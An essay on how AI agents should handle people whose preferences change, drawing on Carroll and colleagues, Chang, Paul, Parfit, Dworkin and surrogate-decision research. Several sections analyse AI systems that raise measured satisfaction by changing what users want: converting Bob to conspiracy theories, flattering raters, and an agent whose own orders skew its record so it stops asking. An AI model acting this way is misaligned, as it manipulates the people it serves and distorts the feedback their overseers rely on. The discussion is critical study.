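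## Which preference counts when it changes, and when the agent changed it

Even if Helen's agent could see every change in what she wants on the day it happened, it might not know what to buy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any request she makes for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. The assistant knows what Alice wanted then and what she wants now, but her instructions don't settle which wish to serve, because she has told it to ignore each one in favor of the other.

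An assistant can also cause the change. In a second version of the story, Alice's assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries about health makes her more satisfied than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

### A model of a person who can change

The usual model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process, in which one fixed reward function scores everything the agent does. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a dynamic-reward decision process (DR-MDP), which has five parts.

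- S is the set of possible states of the world, such as what is in Helen's fridge.
- Θ is the set of possible states of the person. Each state θ includes anything that affects how she evaluates things, so it covers moods and beliefs as well as preferences.
- A is the set of actions open to the agent.
- T gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given the present ones and the agent's action. This is how the agent's actions can change her.
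- R_θ is the reward function that goes with θ. It scores every action in every situation as she would score it in that state.

Two versions of a person can therefore give the same action different scores. A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it gets the highest expected total score when R_θ scores every step. The process is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach.

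Alice's case is ambiguous, but many others are not. If dal was Helen's favourite dinner both before and after she gave up beef, an agent choosing her dinner has no conflict to resolve. A programmer can always turn a dynamic-reward process into an ordinary one by treating the person's state as part of the world, but must still decide which version of the person's preferences to use when scoring outcomes.

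### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist by the next round. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. These are his scores for each action.

| What the system does | Bob's score in his natural state | Bob's score as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Shows him conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |
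| Does nothing | +10 | −100 |

No policy is optimal for both versions of Bob. In his natural state, he wants the system never to show him conspiracy content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, but once he is one, he wants the system always to show it.

One natural rule is to satisfy the preferences Bob has at each moment. The system then maximises the sum of R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), where θt is his state in round t. He starts in his natural state, so the first conspiracy theory subtracts 100 points from the total, but each later one adds 100.

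| Rounds | Total if the system always shows them | Total if it always does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Over three or more rounds, the system scores higher by converting him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person who has two possible states and can't return to the first after entering the second. Suppose the agent can reliably bring about the second state, and the best long-run average score there is higher than any available in the first. Then maximising satisfaction over a long enough period always means changing the person, because any loss from the change happens once and the gain continues. They argue that recommender systems trained on clicks over time come close to maximising satisfaction in this way, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

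Even if the scores are right, concluding that Bob is better off converted assumes that we can add up satisfaction over time and that 100 points mean the same to both versions of him. Adding up the scores also gives each version a reason to exaggerate. Over ten rounds, Bob could protect himself from conversion by scoring the first conspiracy theory below −800. But if his converted self then scored each later one at 200, converting him would again produce the higher total.

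Making the system shortsighted would protect Bob, because converting him isn't worthwhile within two rounds. But it wouldn't protect users from clickbait, which scores high at once and leaves them disillusioned later. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait every time, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this.

### Serving the first preference

An agent could instead judge outcomes by what the person wanted at the start. It would then leave Bob alone if he was in his natural state when it learned his preferences. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he lost interest on his own, it would try to convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob for his preferences again every year might not solve the problem, since the converted Bob would ask for more conspiracy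 theories.

Serving a person's first preference can also change the person. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. His assistant can motivate him to become one, but once he does, he will dislike the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he will then rate that life at −10 points a round.

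### Eight rules and their flaws

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each either encourages influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be much use. The third column shows what each rule does if Bob starts in his natural state and there are at least three rounds.

| Rule | Whose judgment counts | Converts Bob? | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Yes | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
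| Final reward | The person at the end | Yes | Ignores everything they wanted earlier |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | No | Locks in old preferences and can make them miserable |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been at each moment without the AI | No | Can't help them improve on that course, and still pushes the poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the AI leaves their preferences to change as they would have anyway | No | Often allows only doing nothing |
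| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | No | Chooses clickbait and can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One version chosen as correct | Depends on the version | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | No | Often allows only doing nothing |

Under ParetoUD, which stands for Pareto efficiency and "unambiguous desirability", an agent may follow a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as the agent doing nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, the agent must choose one that can't be replaced by another of them that is better for one version of the person and no worse for the rest. Doing nothing always passes, and in Bob's case it is the only policy that does.

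A purchasing agent could easily end up following one of the worse rules by accident. If its developers trained it on the star ratings customers gave after delivery, it would be following something like final reward. Carroll and colleagues make a similar comparison with language models trained on people's ratings of finished replies, where flattery can earn a higher rating.

Another example rules out a large class of rules, not just the eight that failed. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. Once energised, she is glad of the nudges and wants them even for times when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same scores and pattern of change as Bob. If we think the system should leave Bob alone but the trainer should nudge Diana, no rule that uses only these numbers can get both cases right.

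The obvious response is that the numbers omit something important, such as whether the person was misled. A designer could add that to the model, but would first have to decide that it matters. Observing Bob and Diana more wouldn't settle whether it does, because the example already assumes the agent knows every preference they could have and what would cause each one.

### Limits on influence

Later proposals try to specify which kinds of change are acceptable. *Constructive Alignment* argues that AI systems inevitably influence what people want, so designers should limit that influence. It adds five constraints to the aim of making the person's life go well.

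- The agent shouldn't create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants and her longer-term commitments.
- Looking back at the end of the period, she shouldn't wish that things had gone some other way that was readily available.
- The agent may move her preferences only so far and so fast, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline.
- It shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate where her preferences depend on them.
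- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The second constraint alone wouldn't protect Bob, because the converted Bob has no regrets. The third might, because it limits the sum, over time, of the differences between the person's preferences with the agent and under the baseline. Suppose Helen's liking for beef would have fallen by itself from 8 out of 10 to 7, 6 and 5 over three months, but regular deliveries kept it at 8. The monthly differences are 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6. If the limit is 5, the agent has influenced her too much, even though her liking for beef never changed.

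To apply this limit, the agent would need to know how Helen's taste would have developed without the agent's influence, which nobody can observe. *Constructive Alignment* leaves the baseline and all the limits for others to set. It also accepts that a baseline without the AI would be a poor standard for someone with an addiction, who may need help to change.

A person could help set the limits on how an agent changes her preferences. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes preferences about which preferences to have from preferences about how they are formed. Helen might be happy for her agent to win her over to new vegetables with good recipes, but object if it did so by hiding the beef. An agent that knew this could rule out some ways of changing her preferences without deciding whether the new taste was better.

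*The self-unalignment problem*, an essay on AI alignment, objects that such higher-order preferences can conflict too, so they only move the conflict up a level. It also points out that a person's preferences can conflict at a single moment. If someone asks for help to be more productive at work, an assistant could succeed by making them care less about friends, family, sport and art. Carroll and colleagues cite a partial answer from the economist David George, who argued that people's preferences about their preferences change less often than the preferences themselves. Helen, for example, will probably still dislike being tricked after her diet has changed several times.

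Keswani and colleagues, who studied changing judgments about kidney patients, also separate "legitimate" changes, which an AI should follow, from ones it might ignore. They expect people to lose trust in an AI that misses the legitimate ones.

### Earlier and later selves

Philosophers discussed these conflicts long before AI agents existed. Carroll and colleagues recount Parfit's argument that nobody can assess a whole life from outside time, because a person always makes the assessment at a particular moment.

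In his best-known case, a wife acts as something like an agent for her husband. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates, and he intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. When he does ask, in middle age, she may feel that agreeing would betray the young man she married. If a later self can be that different from an earlier one, the husband's present wish doesn't automatically cancel the promise. Alice's assistant is in a similar position to the wife, though the stakes are lower and Alice has changed less.

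In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) considers how to compare two lives when each would give a person different attitudes. Suppose Helen is deciding whether to marry. Positive numbers mean she would like a life, and negative numbers mean she would dislike it.

| | How she feels about the single life | How she feels about the married life |
|---|---|---|
| If she is single | 0 | −2 |
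| If she is married | 8 | 6 |

Suppose a woman would prefer the single life whether she was single or married, so it seems to be better for her. But she would feel neutral about her life if she were single and like it if she were married. If a life is good for someone when she likes it while living it, then only the married life is good for her, so the single life can't be better. Bykvist resolves the contradiction by giving up the idea that her preference between the two lives determines which is better, and instead judges each life by how she would feel about it while leading it.

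This could count in favour of converting Bob, who would enjoy his new life. But Bykvist assumes that only rational, autonomous and authentic desires count, and Bob's new ones may not qualify. He also assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each life, which sets aside conflicts like Alice's between earlier and later selves.

Bykvist also draws a distinction that is more useful to an agent, between desires that depend on their own persistence and desires that don't. Someone who wants to be honest in ten years' time wants this even if she will have stopped caring about honesty by then. If Helen gave up beef because she no longer enjoyed it, her agent can start ordering it again when she likes it again, but if she gave it up for the climate, her earlier decision may still count against a later craving. The agent could ask for her reason when she announces the decision.

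Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes taking a weighted average of the values of a person's past, present and future selves. His example of Fernando is close to Parfit's nobleman. Fernando can irreversibly commit 10% of his future pension to effective charities, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. In *Choosing for changing selves I*, Pettigrew argues that in such cases a person should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values. On this view, favouring only the self who is deciding would be like letting one member of a group decide for everyone.

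The result then depends on the weights. Let w be the weight on Bob's natural values and 1 − w the weight on his converted ones. Showing him conspiracy theories is worth −100w + 100(1 − w) per round, and doing nothing is worth 10w − 100(1 − w). The system should leave him alone only if w is greater than about 0.65, so with equal weights it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

Pettigrew devotes the second part of the book to how much weight each self should get. Carroll and colleagues doubt that the weights can be set cleanly for a series of decisions, because a person who reconsiders them each time may keep abandoning her plans. Setting them is also harder if an agent can affect which selves come to exist. If each self's weight depended on how long it lasted, the agent could give an easily pleased self more weight by creating it early.

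Some changes of this kind seem harmless. In an example from Pettigrew, Aneri is choosing between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She values self-direction slightly less than conformity, and police work would probably make her value conformity more, until the job suited her very well. People often take jobs that change their values in this way, and few would call it manipulation. It would be more troubling if an agent applied to the police for her because it predicted that she would be easier to satisfy there.

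An agent could avoid choosing how to weight a person's earlier and later selves by acting only where they agree. Thaler and Sunstein, whose paternalism Rizzo and Whitman criticised, had proposed that a government may nudge people if they end up better off "as judged by themselves". In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) discusses the worry that people may approve afterwards only because the nudge changed their values. According to Carroll and colleagues, he suggests a stricter test, in which people must approve both before and after. ParetoUD generalises this test and is similarly cautious, but an agent could easily use the simpler version for groceries. It could ask Helen whether she would like to be introduced to new vegetables, then ask three months later whether she is glad.

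### Helping without a theory

Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people generally help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of changing selves. A flatmate who has promised to hide your biscuits will probably ask on Wednesday whether you really want them back, and then give you two. None of the eight rules produces that answer, but you would probably find it acceptable. Likewise, countries still hold elections even though theorists have proved that no method of combining different people's preferences has every property we might want.

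This is a good reply to the view that an agent needs the correct theory before it can buy food, but it is less reassuring about agents trained to maximise a score. A flatmate has little to gain from changing how you feel about biscuits, and hasn't learned how to do it by interacting with a million other people. We also judge whether help was acceptable partly by asking the person who received it, and this check fails if the helper has changed what that person would say.

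### Three rounds of mince

Delegation also makes changes in preference harder to see, because a person who hands her shopping to an agent makes fewer choices herself. The record of her choices may still grow if the system logs the agent's purchases as hers.

In the earlier example, Helen ordered chilli 100 times, 80 with beef and 20 with lentils. Suppose her agent now buys the ingredients every week, always picks whichever she has bought more often, and adds each purchase to her record. Each round lasts six months, or 26 orders. The last column shows what the agent should believe from Helen's own 100 orders if her tastes have a 5% chance each month of reversing, so that she would pick lentils 80% of the time.

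| | Beef and lentil orders on record | Chance she would pick beef, from the record | Chance the agent should assign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 and 20 | 80% | 80% |
| After round 1 | 106 and 20 | 84% | 66% |
| After round 2 | 132 and 20 | 87% | 58% |
| After round 3 | 158 and 20 | 89% | 55% |

In the first round, Helen gives up beef, tells nobody and passes the mince to Ruth. The agent learns nothing about her, but its record now contains 26 more beef orders.

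By the second round, the record also leads the agent not to ask when it should. As before, a wrong order costs $10 and a question costs $2, so the agent should ask once the chance of error passes 20%. The true chance is 34%, but the agent estimates it at 16% and doesn't ask.

Suppose that in the third round Helen gets tired of giving mince away, cooks some and finds that she enjoys it. The agent's prediction is now correct, partly because of the agent's own actions. Her satisfaction goes up, so by the real-time rule the agent has done well. Helen might have disagreed at the time she gave up beef, but nothing in the record shows that she ever gave it up.

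If Helen took over the shopping again and bought only lentils for the weekly chilli, she would need 138 orders, or more than two and a half years, before the record showed the two as equal. At the start, she would have needed 60.

The designer can prevent the false confidence by recording who made each choice and counting only Helen's. The estimate would then stay at 80% instead of rising. But it should fall, so the agent must also become less certain over time. To learn what she wants now, the agent needs fresh evidence, which it could get by letting her choose the chilli once a month with nothing already in the basket.

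### Measured effects of recommender systems

Recommender systems have created similar loops for years. Platforms infer what people like from what they click, but what people click depends on what the platform shows them. Franklin and colleagues add that behaviour also shapes preferences, so the loop can gradually change what people like. They note that many platforms have stopped relying on users' ratings because behaviour predicts users' future actions more accurately than ratings do.

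In 2018 Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt simulated a recommender that learns from people who already follow its recommendations, much as Helen's agent learns from its own orders. The simulated users came to behave more alike but were no better served.

In 2020, David Holtz and colleagues reported a field experiment on Spotify in which some users got podcast recommendations based on their music history, and others got podcasts that were popular with people of their age and sex. The personalised recommendations increased listening by about 29% and reduced the variety of podcasts each person heard by about 12%. The experiment doesn't show whether people's tastes narrowed or they just came across fewer kinds of podcast, but an agent that learned from their listening would infer narrower tastes either way.

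*Constructive Alignment* cites two experiments on Facebook. In one, with 689,003 users, changing which posts people saw slightly shifted the emotions they expressed in their own posts, by about one word in a thousand. In the other, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. They also used Facebook less after the experiment ended, so using it had probably created some of their earlier wish to use it. Neither experiment involved an agent that buys things, and such an agent could have a larger or smaller effect.

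Users can steer a system by changing the behaviour it learns from. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user who decides rationally whether to open a recommended item, but then decides on impulse how long to stay. The algorithm learns from how long she stays. To steer it towards what she really wants, she may have to turn down something tempting now to get better recommendations later, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much she values the future. Helen could train her agent in the same way by refusing biscuits she would enjoy today, but only if it still gave her a chance to refuse them.

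## Judgments that may have to stay with the person

Some judgments may have to stay with a person for reasons unrelated to how well an agent predicts their choices. Helen can't let her agent decide her vote, even if it would always choose the candidate she would have chosen, though she can let it buy biscuits and accept that it sometimes picks the wrong ones. Other possible examples include choosing a career, marrying, having a child, and deciding on medical treatment for someone who can no longer speak.

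- Would more data help?
- Is there yet a fact to know?
- Does it matter that the person decides?

Once Helen gave up beef on Tuesday, there was a fact about what she wanted to eat, and more data would have helped her agent learn it. Few people would think she had to pick the lentils herself.

### Sorbet, pie and whipped cream

In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) starts with a choice between cold, tart lemon sorbet and warm, sweet apple pie, where all that matters is which tastes better to you right now. You try both, and neither tastes better. You then add enough whipped cream to make the pie definitely nicer than it was, but you may find that it still doesn't taste better than the sorbet. If so, the original desserts weren't equally good, because improving one of two equally good desserts would make it taste better than the other.

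Chang calls this the small-improvement argument. Let A be the plain pie, A+ the pie with cream, and B the sorbet.

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good, because anything better than A would then also be better than B.

Chang uses taste as her example because you are the authority on what tastes better to you, so it is hard to attribute the result to missing information. She thinks many choices between careers have the same structure. If you can't decide between law and philosophy, a slightly higher salary in one of them probably won't make the choice clear.

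Some philosophers conclude that such options can't be compared at all. Chang replies that they can be compared and are "on a par". She classifies comparisons by whether the difference between two options favours one of them and whether it has any size.

| Relation | Does the difference favour one option? | Does it have any size? |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | Yes | Yes |
| Equally good | No | No |
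| On a par | No | Yes |

Sorbet and pie taste very different, but the difference doesn't make either one better. Parity also differs from equality in that it doesn't carry through a chain of comparisons. The pie with cream is on a par with the sorbet, and the sorbet with the plain pie, yet the pie with cream is better than the plain pie.

An agent that gives each option a single number can't represent these three judgments together. If the plain pie and the sorbet both score 5, the pie with cream scores more than 5 and so ranks above the sorbet. If the plain pie and the sorbet have different scores, one of them already ranked higher before the cream was added.

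Choices could reveal a problem with the numbers. Suppose Helen picks pie with cream over plain pie 99 times in 100, and splits her choices evenly between plain pie and sorbet. Under the logit rule, she should also pick pie with cream over sorbet 99 times in 100. If she picks it only 55 times, the rule doesn't fit her. But that wouldn't prove parity, because her appetite for something warm may vary from day to day, raising and lowering her liking for both pies together. A model with ordinary but changing utilities could explain the pattern.

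### Creating a reason by committing

Chang distinguishes "given" reasons, which come from outside the will, such as the fact that law pays well, from "will-based" reasons, which people create by committing themselves to something. If law and philosophy are on a par for you, you can commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and this may give you most reason to become a philosopher. Someone else with the same given reasons could commit to the security of law, and neither of you would have made a mistake.

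On Chang's view, a commitment can settle a choice only when the given reasons are on a par, so nobody can create a good reason for murder by committing to it. Unlike a promise, a commitment doesn't need anyone else's acceptance, and the person can withdraw it a moment later.

If Chang is right, there is no fact about which career Helen has most reason to choose until she commits to one. An agent with complete data might still predict her commitment, whereas Buchanan claims that nobody could know a choice in advance. But for Chang, even an accurate prediction doesn't create the reason. In an interview with Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper (*Ruth Chang*, 2026), she compared AI to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. None of these choices has to be bad, but the child becomes the person the parents wanted. She added that machines can't commit for us.

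However, Chang thinks people can rationally "drift" into an option instead of committing to it. They might choose it because it is easy or will please their parents, without standing behind it. She told Cherwell that this would be a shame. She thinks even choices between haircuts or toasters can be hard. If two toasters are on a par for Helen and she would have drifted into one of them, her agent can pick for her without taking away anything important. The case for leaving a hard choice to her is much stronger when a commitment would shape her next thirty years.

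### Handing hard choices back

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang expects machines to make more and more decisions for people. She proposes designing them to recognise hard choices, so that people come in at those points. Many existing systems involve people at other points, for example to approve or stop an action, or to answer questions when the machine is unsure what they want. Chang cites the philosopher Bryce Goodman, who argues that hard choices place a "hard limit" on AI that makes decisions, but she thinks a different design could accommodate them. According to Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, she is leading a project on such a design, funded by a public grant for AI safety research.

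Villiger (2026) points out in *AI-assisted rational decision-making* that hard choices are difficult to recognise because behaviour hardly shows them. If tennis and football are on a par for you and you commit to tennis, you will choose tennis next time, just like someone who always preferred it. If you drift instead of committing, you may play tennis one week and football the next, like someone who is indifferent.

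This confusion does no harm when an agent books next Saturday's court. By Chang's account, your commitment has given you more reason to play tennis, so the agent is right to book it. Harm is more likely before a commitment. If Helen asks for advice about two careers, an agent that always produces a ranking may present one as the best and hide that the choice was open. Villiger notes that parity typically arises in life-changing choices like this, because they involve conflicts between fundamental values.

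He suggests that an AI system could flag possible parity when the values at stake differ in kind, neither outweighs the other, and the data fit several equally reasonable explanations. But data about people nearly always fit several explanations, so that last condition would rule out few cases. The system would also need to know which values were at stake.

An agent could instead try Chang's experiment on the person. If Helen can't choose between two flats, the agent could ask whether she would choose one if its rent were $20 a month lower. If so, she was probably close to indifferent. If not, the flats may be on a par, or she may not know enough about them yet. The agent could then ask what else she would like to find out. If she can't think of anything, parity becomes more plausible.

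Villiger also thinks that AI can help people commit. Someone torn between medicine and philosophy might find while talking to a chatbot that she wants to be a person who takes responsibility for others. She might also recognise a reason in the chatbot's reply and make it her own. But if she just asked it what to do and followed the answer, she would have no reason of her own for the choice.

### Vagueness and ignorance

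In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang acknowledges that most philosophers who write about hard cases explain them by vagueness. On this view, "a better career" is vague in the way "bald" is, so some careers are neither clearly better than others nor clearly not better, just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

Chang replies that we can settle whether a borderline man is bald by stipulating where baldness begins, but stipulating that banking is a better career than interior design doesn't tell us which is better. One objection is that the career question only seems open because so much depends on it. Chang therefore gives the example of a teacher comparing two very different finger paintings. Little depends on which is more beautiful, but the teacher still can't settle the question by stipulation.

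Chang's argument for parity also has to show that the options are comparable. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), part of her argument uses a chain of small steps to compare the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. A hopeless painter is plainly less creative than Mozart, so the two are comparable. The chain continues through slightly better painters until it reaches Michelangelo. If no small step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable". A similar chain would prove that nobody ever goes bald, since losing one hair never makes someone bald.

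Others think that one option is always better or the two are equal, even if we can't tell which. *Parity versus Ignorance* (2023) defends the view that hard choices are hard because we cannot find out how the options compare. *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2022) gives an argument that would rule out parity.

Suppose a career as a clarinettist is on a par with a career as a lawyer, and remains so if the clarinettist earns an extra $10 a year. The same should be true at other levels of pay. In a series of otherwise identical clarinet careers, each paying $10 a year more than the last and running from one that isn't good to one that is, some career that isn't good comes just before a good one. Some legal career should then be on a par with both. But if that legal career is good, it is better than the clarinet career that isn't, and if it isn't good, the good clarinet career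 is better than it. Either way, it can't be on a par with both.

The argument relies on the principle that if one thing is good and another isn't, the first is better. A defender of parity must reject this principle or hold that parity disappears, for no clear reason, at the border between good and not good. Both replies are awkward, but people who find the argument convincing have to accept that a $10 raise can turn a career that wasn't good into a good one, or explain that by vagueness.

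Observing more of Helen's purchases won't reveal which career is better if her ignorance is irresolvable, the comparison is vague, or the options are on a par. An agent can recognize this limit without knowing which view is right. The views differ on what is lost if somebody else chooses. If the comparison is vague, the agent could pick either career without making a mistake about which is better. If Helen's ignorance is irresolvable, her guess may be no better than the agent's. On Chang's view, she would lose the chance to create a reason for one career by committing to it.

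### Choices whose value only experience can teach

In a transformative choice, a person chooses a kind of experience she has never had. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that standard decision theory fails in such cases, because it needs a value for each possible outcome as well as a probability. Someone who has never been a parent can look up the probability that a baby will sleep badly, but Paul argues that she can't know what being a parent would be like for her, and so can't put a value on it. Having a child may also change what she values, for example from parties to evenings at home.

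Villiger argues that AI can't fill this gap, because the necessary data don't exist. An AI system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend learns from records of who did. A system that predicts how much Helen would value parenthood would need records of how much others valued it, on a scale that also applied to her. But utilities have no natural zero or unit. To use a parent's rating of 80, Helen would have to match two points on that parent's scale with two on her own, as in converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, and Villiger thinks nobody has such points.

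Researchers can ask parents to rate how much they like being parents, from 1 to 7. But people may use the same words differently, the steps between ratings may not be equal, and liking something is only part of its value. Inferring preferences from behaviour doesn't help either, because people who chose to have a first child didn't know the value of being a parent when they chose.

Villiger concludes that a system predicting whether Helen would enjoy parenthood must rely on other people's experience of parenthood or on Helen's experience of something else. This holds even if the system has her messages and viewing habits. If she watches a lot of baby videos, that predicts nothing until the system adds a generalisation, such as that people who watch more baby videos enjoy parenthood more, and this comes from other people. The system could instead use a generalisation from her own life, for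 example that she usually enjoys the things she writes about warmly, but none of the evidence for that concerns parenthood.

This shows that the forecast will be uncertain, but it doesn't show that AI can't help. Every prediction about something new relies on a generalisation. Several philosophers have replied to Paul that we can reasonably estimate a choice's value from the testimony of people who have made it. We also have good reason to avoid being eaten by a shark, even though none of us has experienced it. Coarse ratings can also be useful when most of the answers agree. If 80% of people much like Helen said that having a child made their lives better, she would have some reason to expect the same.

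Testimony has weaknesses too. Most of the parents in such a survey wanted children, and they judge parenthood by values that parenthood may have given them, which raises the conflict between earlier and later selves again. Paul objects that a forecast based on other people has Helen decide by an average person's values. How parenthood changes someone also depends partly on the child, who doesn't exist yet when the forecast is made.

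Villiger considers a more ambitious idea, in which Helen talks to a digital twin of herself that has been changed as parenthood would change her. He doubts this would be better than talking to a real parent who used to be much like her, since the real parent at least knows what parenthood is like.

An agent can still make some choices for a person who doesn't know how she will value the outcome. Paul also discusses tasting durian, a strong-smelling fruit, for the first time. Helen can't know what it tastes like until she tries it, but her agent could order one, and if she hated it she would lose a few dollars. Having a child can't be undone, and it commits her body, her time and usually another adult. These are better reasons for her to make the decision herself than the fact that she can't know beforehand what parenthood will be like.

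### Patients who can no longer answer

Helen's agent can wait for her next choice or ask her a question. Doctors treating an unconscious patient can't do either, so in many countries they ask a relative or another surrogate to judge what the patient would have wanted.

In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler combined 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time, and did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment preferences with them beforehand. In 2000, William Smucker and colleagues had found that predicting that each patient would want what most patients wanted was about as accurate as asking the surrogate the patient had chosen.

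Patients can also write down their wishes in an advance directive while they are still able to decide. In a 2014 review, Catherine Auriemma and colleagues found that in 17 of the 24 studies with enough data, more than 70% of preferences about end-of-life care stayed the same over time. Seriously ill people changed their minds less than older people in better health, and wishes to refuse treatment were generally more stable than wishes to receive it.

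Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor" in 2014, which would estimate a patient's wishes from those of similar people. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues suggested a personalised version that would also use the patient's emails, blogs and social media posts. Villiger objects that personal data only help the system place the patient in a narrower group, so the prediction still rests on what others wanted. That is a fair description, but a group-based prediction could still be the better guide, because the alternative is usually a relative, and relatives are wrong about the patient's wishes about a third of the time. The harder problem is that language models have so far captured little of what is specific to one person's answer to a given question.

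A predictor's accuracy score, like a digital twin's, could also fail to reflect changes of mind. Researchers can test a predictor only against the answers of patients who can still respond, or against what others said before they lost that ability. Suppose it matches patients' last known wishes on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and 20% of those wishes would have changed since. If its errors are independent of those changes, it is right about what patients would want now 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). A directive that recorded the same last wishes would be right 80% of the time.

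There may also be no definite preference to predict. An unconscious patient, for example, has no current opinion about a ventilator. We can ask what she would have said, but if she never thought about ventilators, her answer might have depended on who explained them and how.

Patients also care about who decides, not just how accurately their preferences are predicted. In 2000, Christina Puchalski and colleagues reported that more than 70% of patients in each of two American studies would rather have their family and doctor decide about resuscitation than have their own stated preferences followed. Using a predictor to overrule the family would go against these patients' wishes, even if it correctly predicted the treatment they wanted. A patient with no close relatives might welcome the predictor.

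Villiger also cites a suggestion by Schwan that a personalised predictor might help to justify overruling patients who can still decide, if their decision conflicts with their deeper commitments. This goes much further than helping a family guess what a patient would want. A patient who can still speak may have changed her mind, and a system trained on her old emails would still predict her earlier preferences.

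### Margo's two sets of wishes

A person with dementia may have clear wishes that conflict with equally clear wishes they held earlier. In 1991 a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She enjoyed peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, painted much the same picture again and again, and read mysteries, although her place in the book changed from day to day. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known.

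The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's, in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He imagined that before her illness she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease if she developed Alzheimer's, and that she now had pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. Dworkin distinguished "experiential" interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from "critical" interests, which concern what makes a life as a whole good. He argued that Margo could no longer form views about her life as a whole, so her earlier views still applied. He concluded that respecting her meant withholding the antibiotics, even though she was happy.

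Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in 1995 that many people have no such detailed plan for their whole lives. They may also sign a directive with a mistaken picture of dementia, and they can't revise it once they learn what it is like. She thought doctors should give more weight to Margo as she is now, since she would lose a life she enjoyed if they followed her directive. Agnieszka Jaworska added in 1999 that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, not just feel pleasure and pain. If so, Margo may still have the critical interests that Dworkin thought she had lost.

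Better prediction would do little to settle whether to give Margo antibiotics. Dworkin and Dresser could agree on every fact about what she used to want and what she enjoys now, and still disagree about treating her. Saying that Margo should decide doesn't resolve the dispute, because it is about which of her judgments counts as her decision.

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 makes an advance refusal of treatment invalid if the person has since done something "clearly inconsistent" with it. The wording doesn't make clear whether enjoying life with dementia is inconsistent with an earlier refusal of life-prolonging treatment.

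### Decisions that the law reserves

The same Act allows others to make many decisions for an adult who can't make them herself, as long as they act in her best interests and consider her past and present wishes. Sections 27 to 29 list exceptions. Nobody may use the Act to consent on her behalf to marriage, a civil partnership, sexual relations or the adoption of her child (section 27), or to decide how she votes in a referendum or an election for public office (section 29).

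Section 28 excludes treatment for mental disorder when the Mental Health Act regulates that treatment. Doctors can sometimes give such treatment without the patient's consent, so section 28 moves the decision to another set of rules rather than reserving it for the patient.

The Act's bars on making marriage and voting decisions for someone else apply even when the substitute would decide accurately. Suppose a woman has voted for the same party for forty years and tells her daughter that she will do so again. She then has a severe stroke and can no longer make the decision. Her daughter knows almost for certain how she would vote, but the Act still doesn't allow the daughter to decide for her.

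Such rules exist partly to prevent abuse, and that reason would weaken if a substitute could be shown to be reliable and honest. Another reason would remain, because marrying someone is partly an act of consent, and even a perfect prediction that a person would say yes doesn't mean they have consented. Similarly, if a government counted predicted votes instead of holding an election, it might get the same result, but its citizens would not have chosen who governs them.

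Someone else may still be able to deliver a decision that the person has already made. British voters can appoint a proxy to cast their vote, and in Montana a stand-in can take part in a wedding for an absent soldier who has agreed to the marriage. An AI agent could in principle deliver such decisions too.

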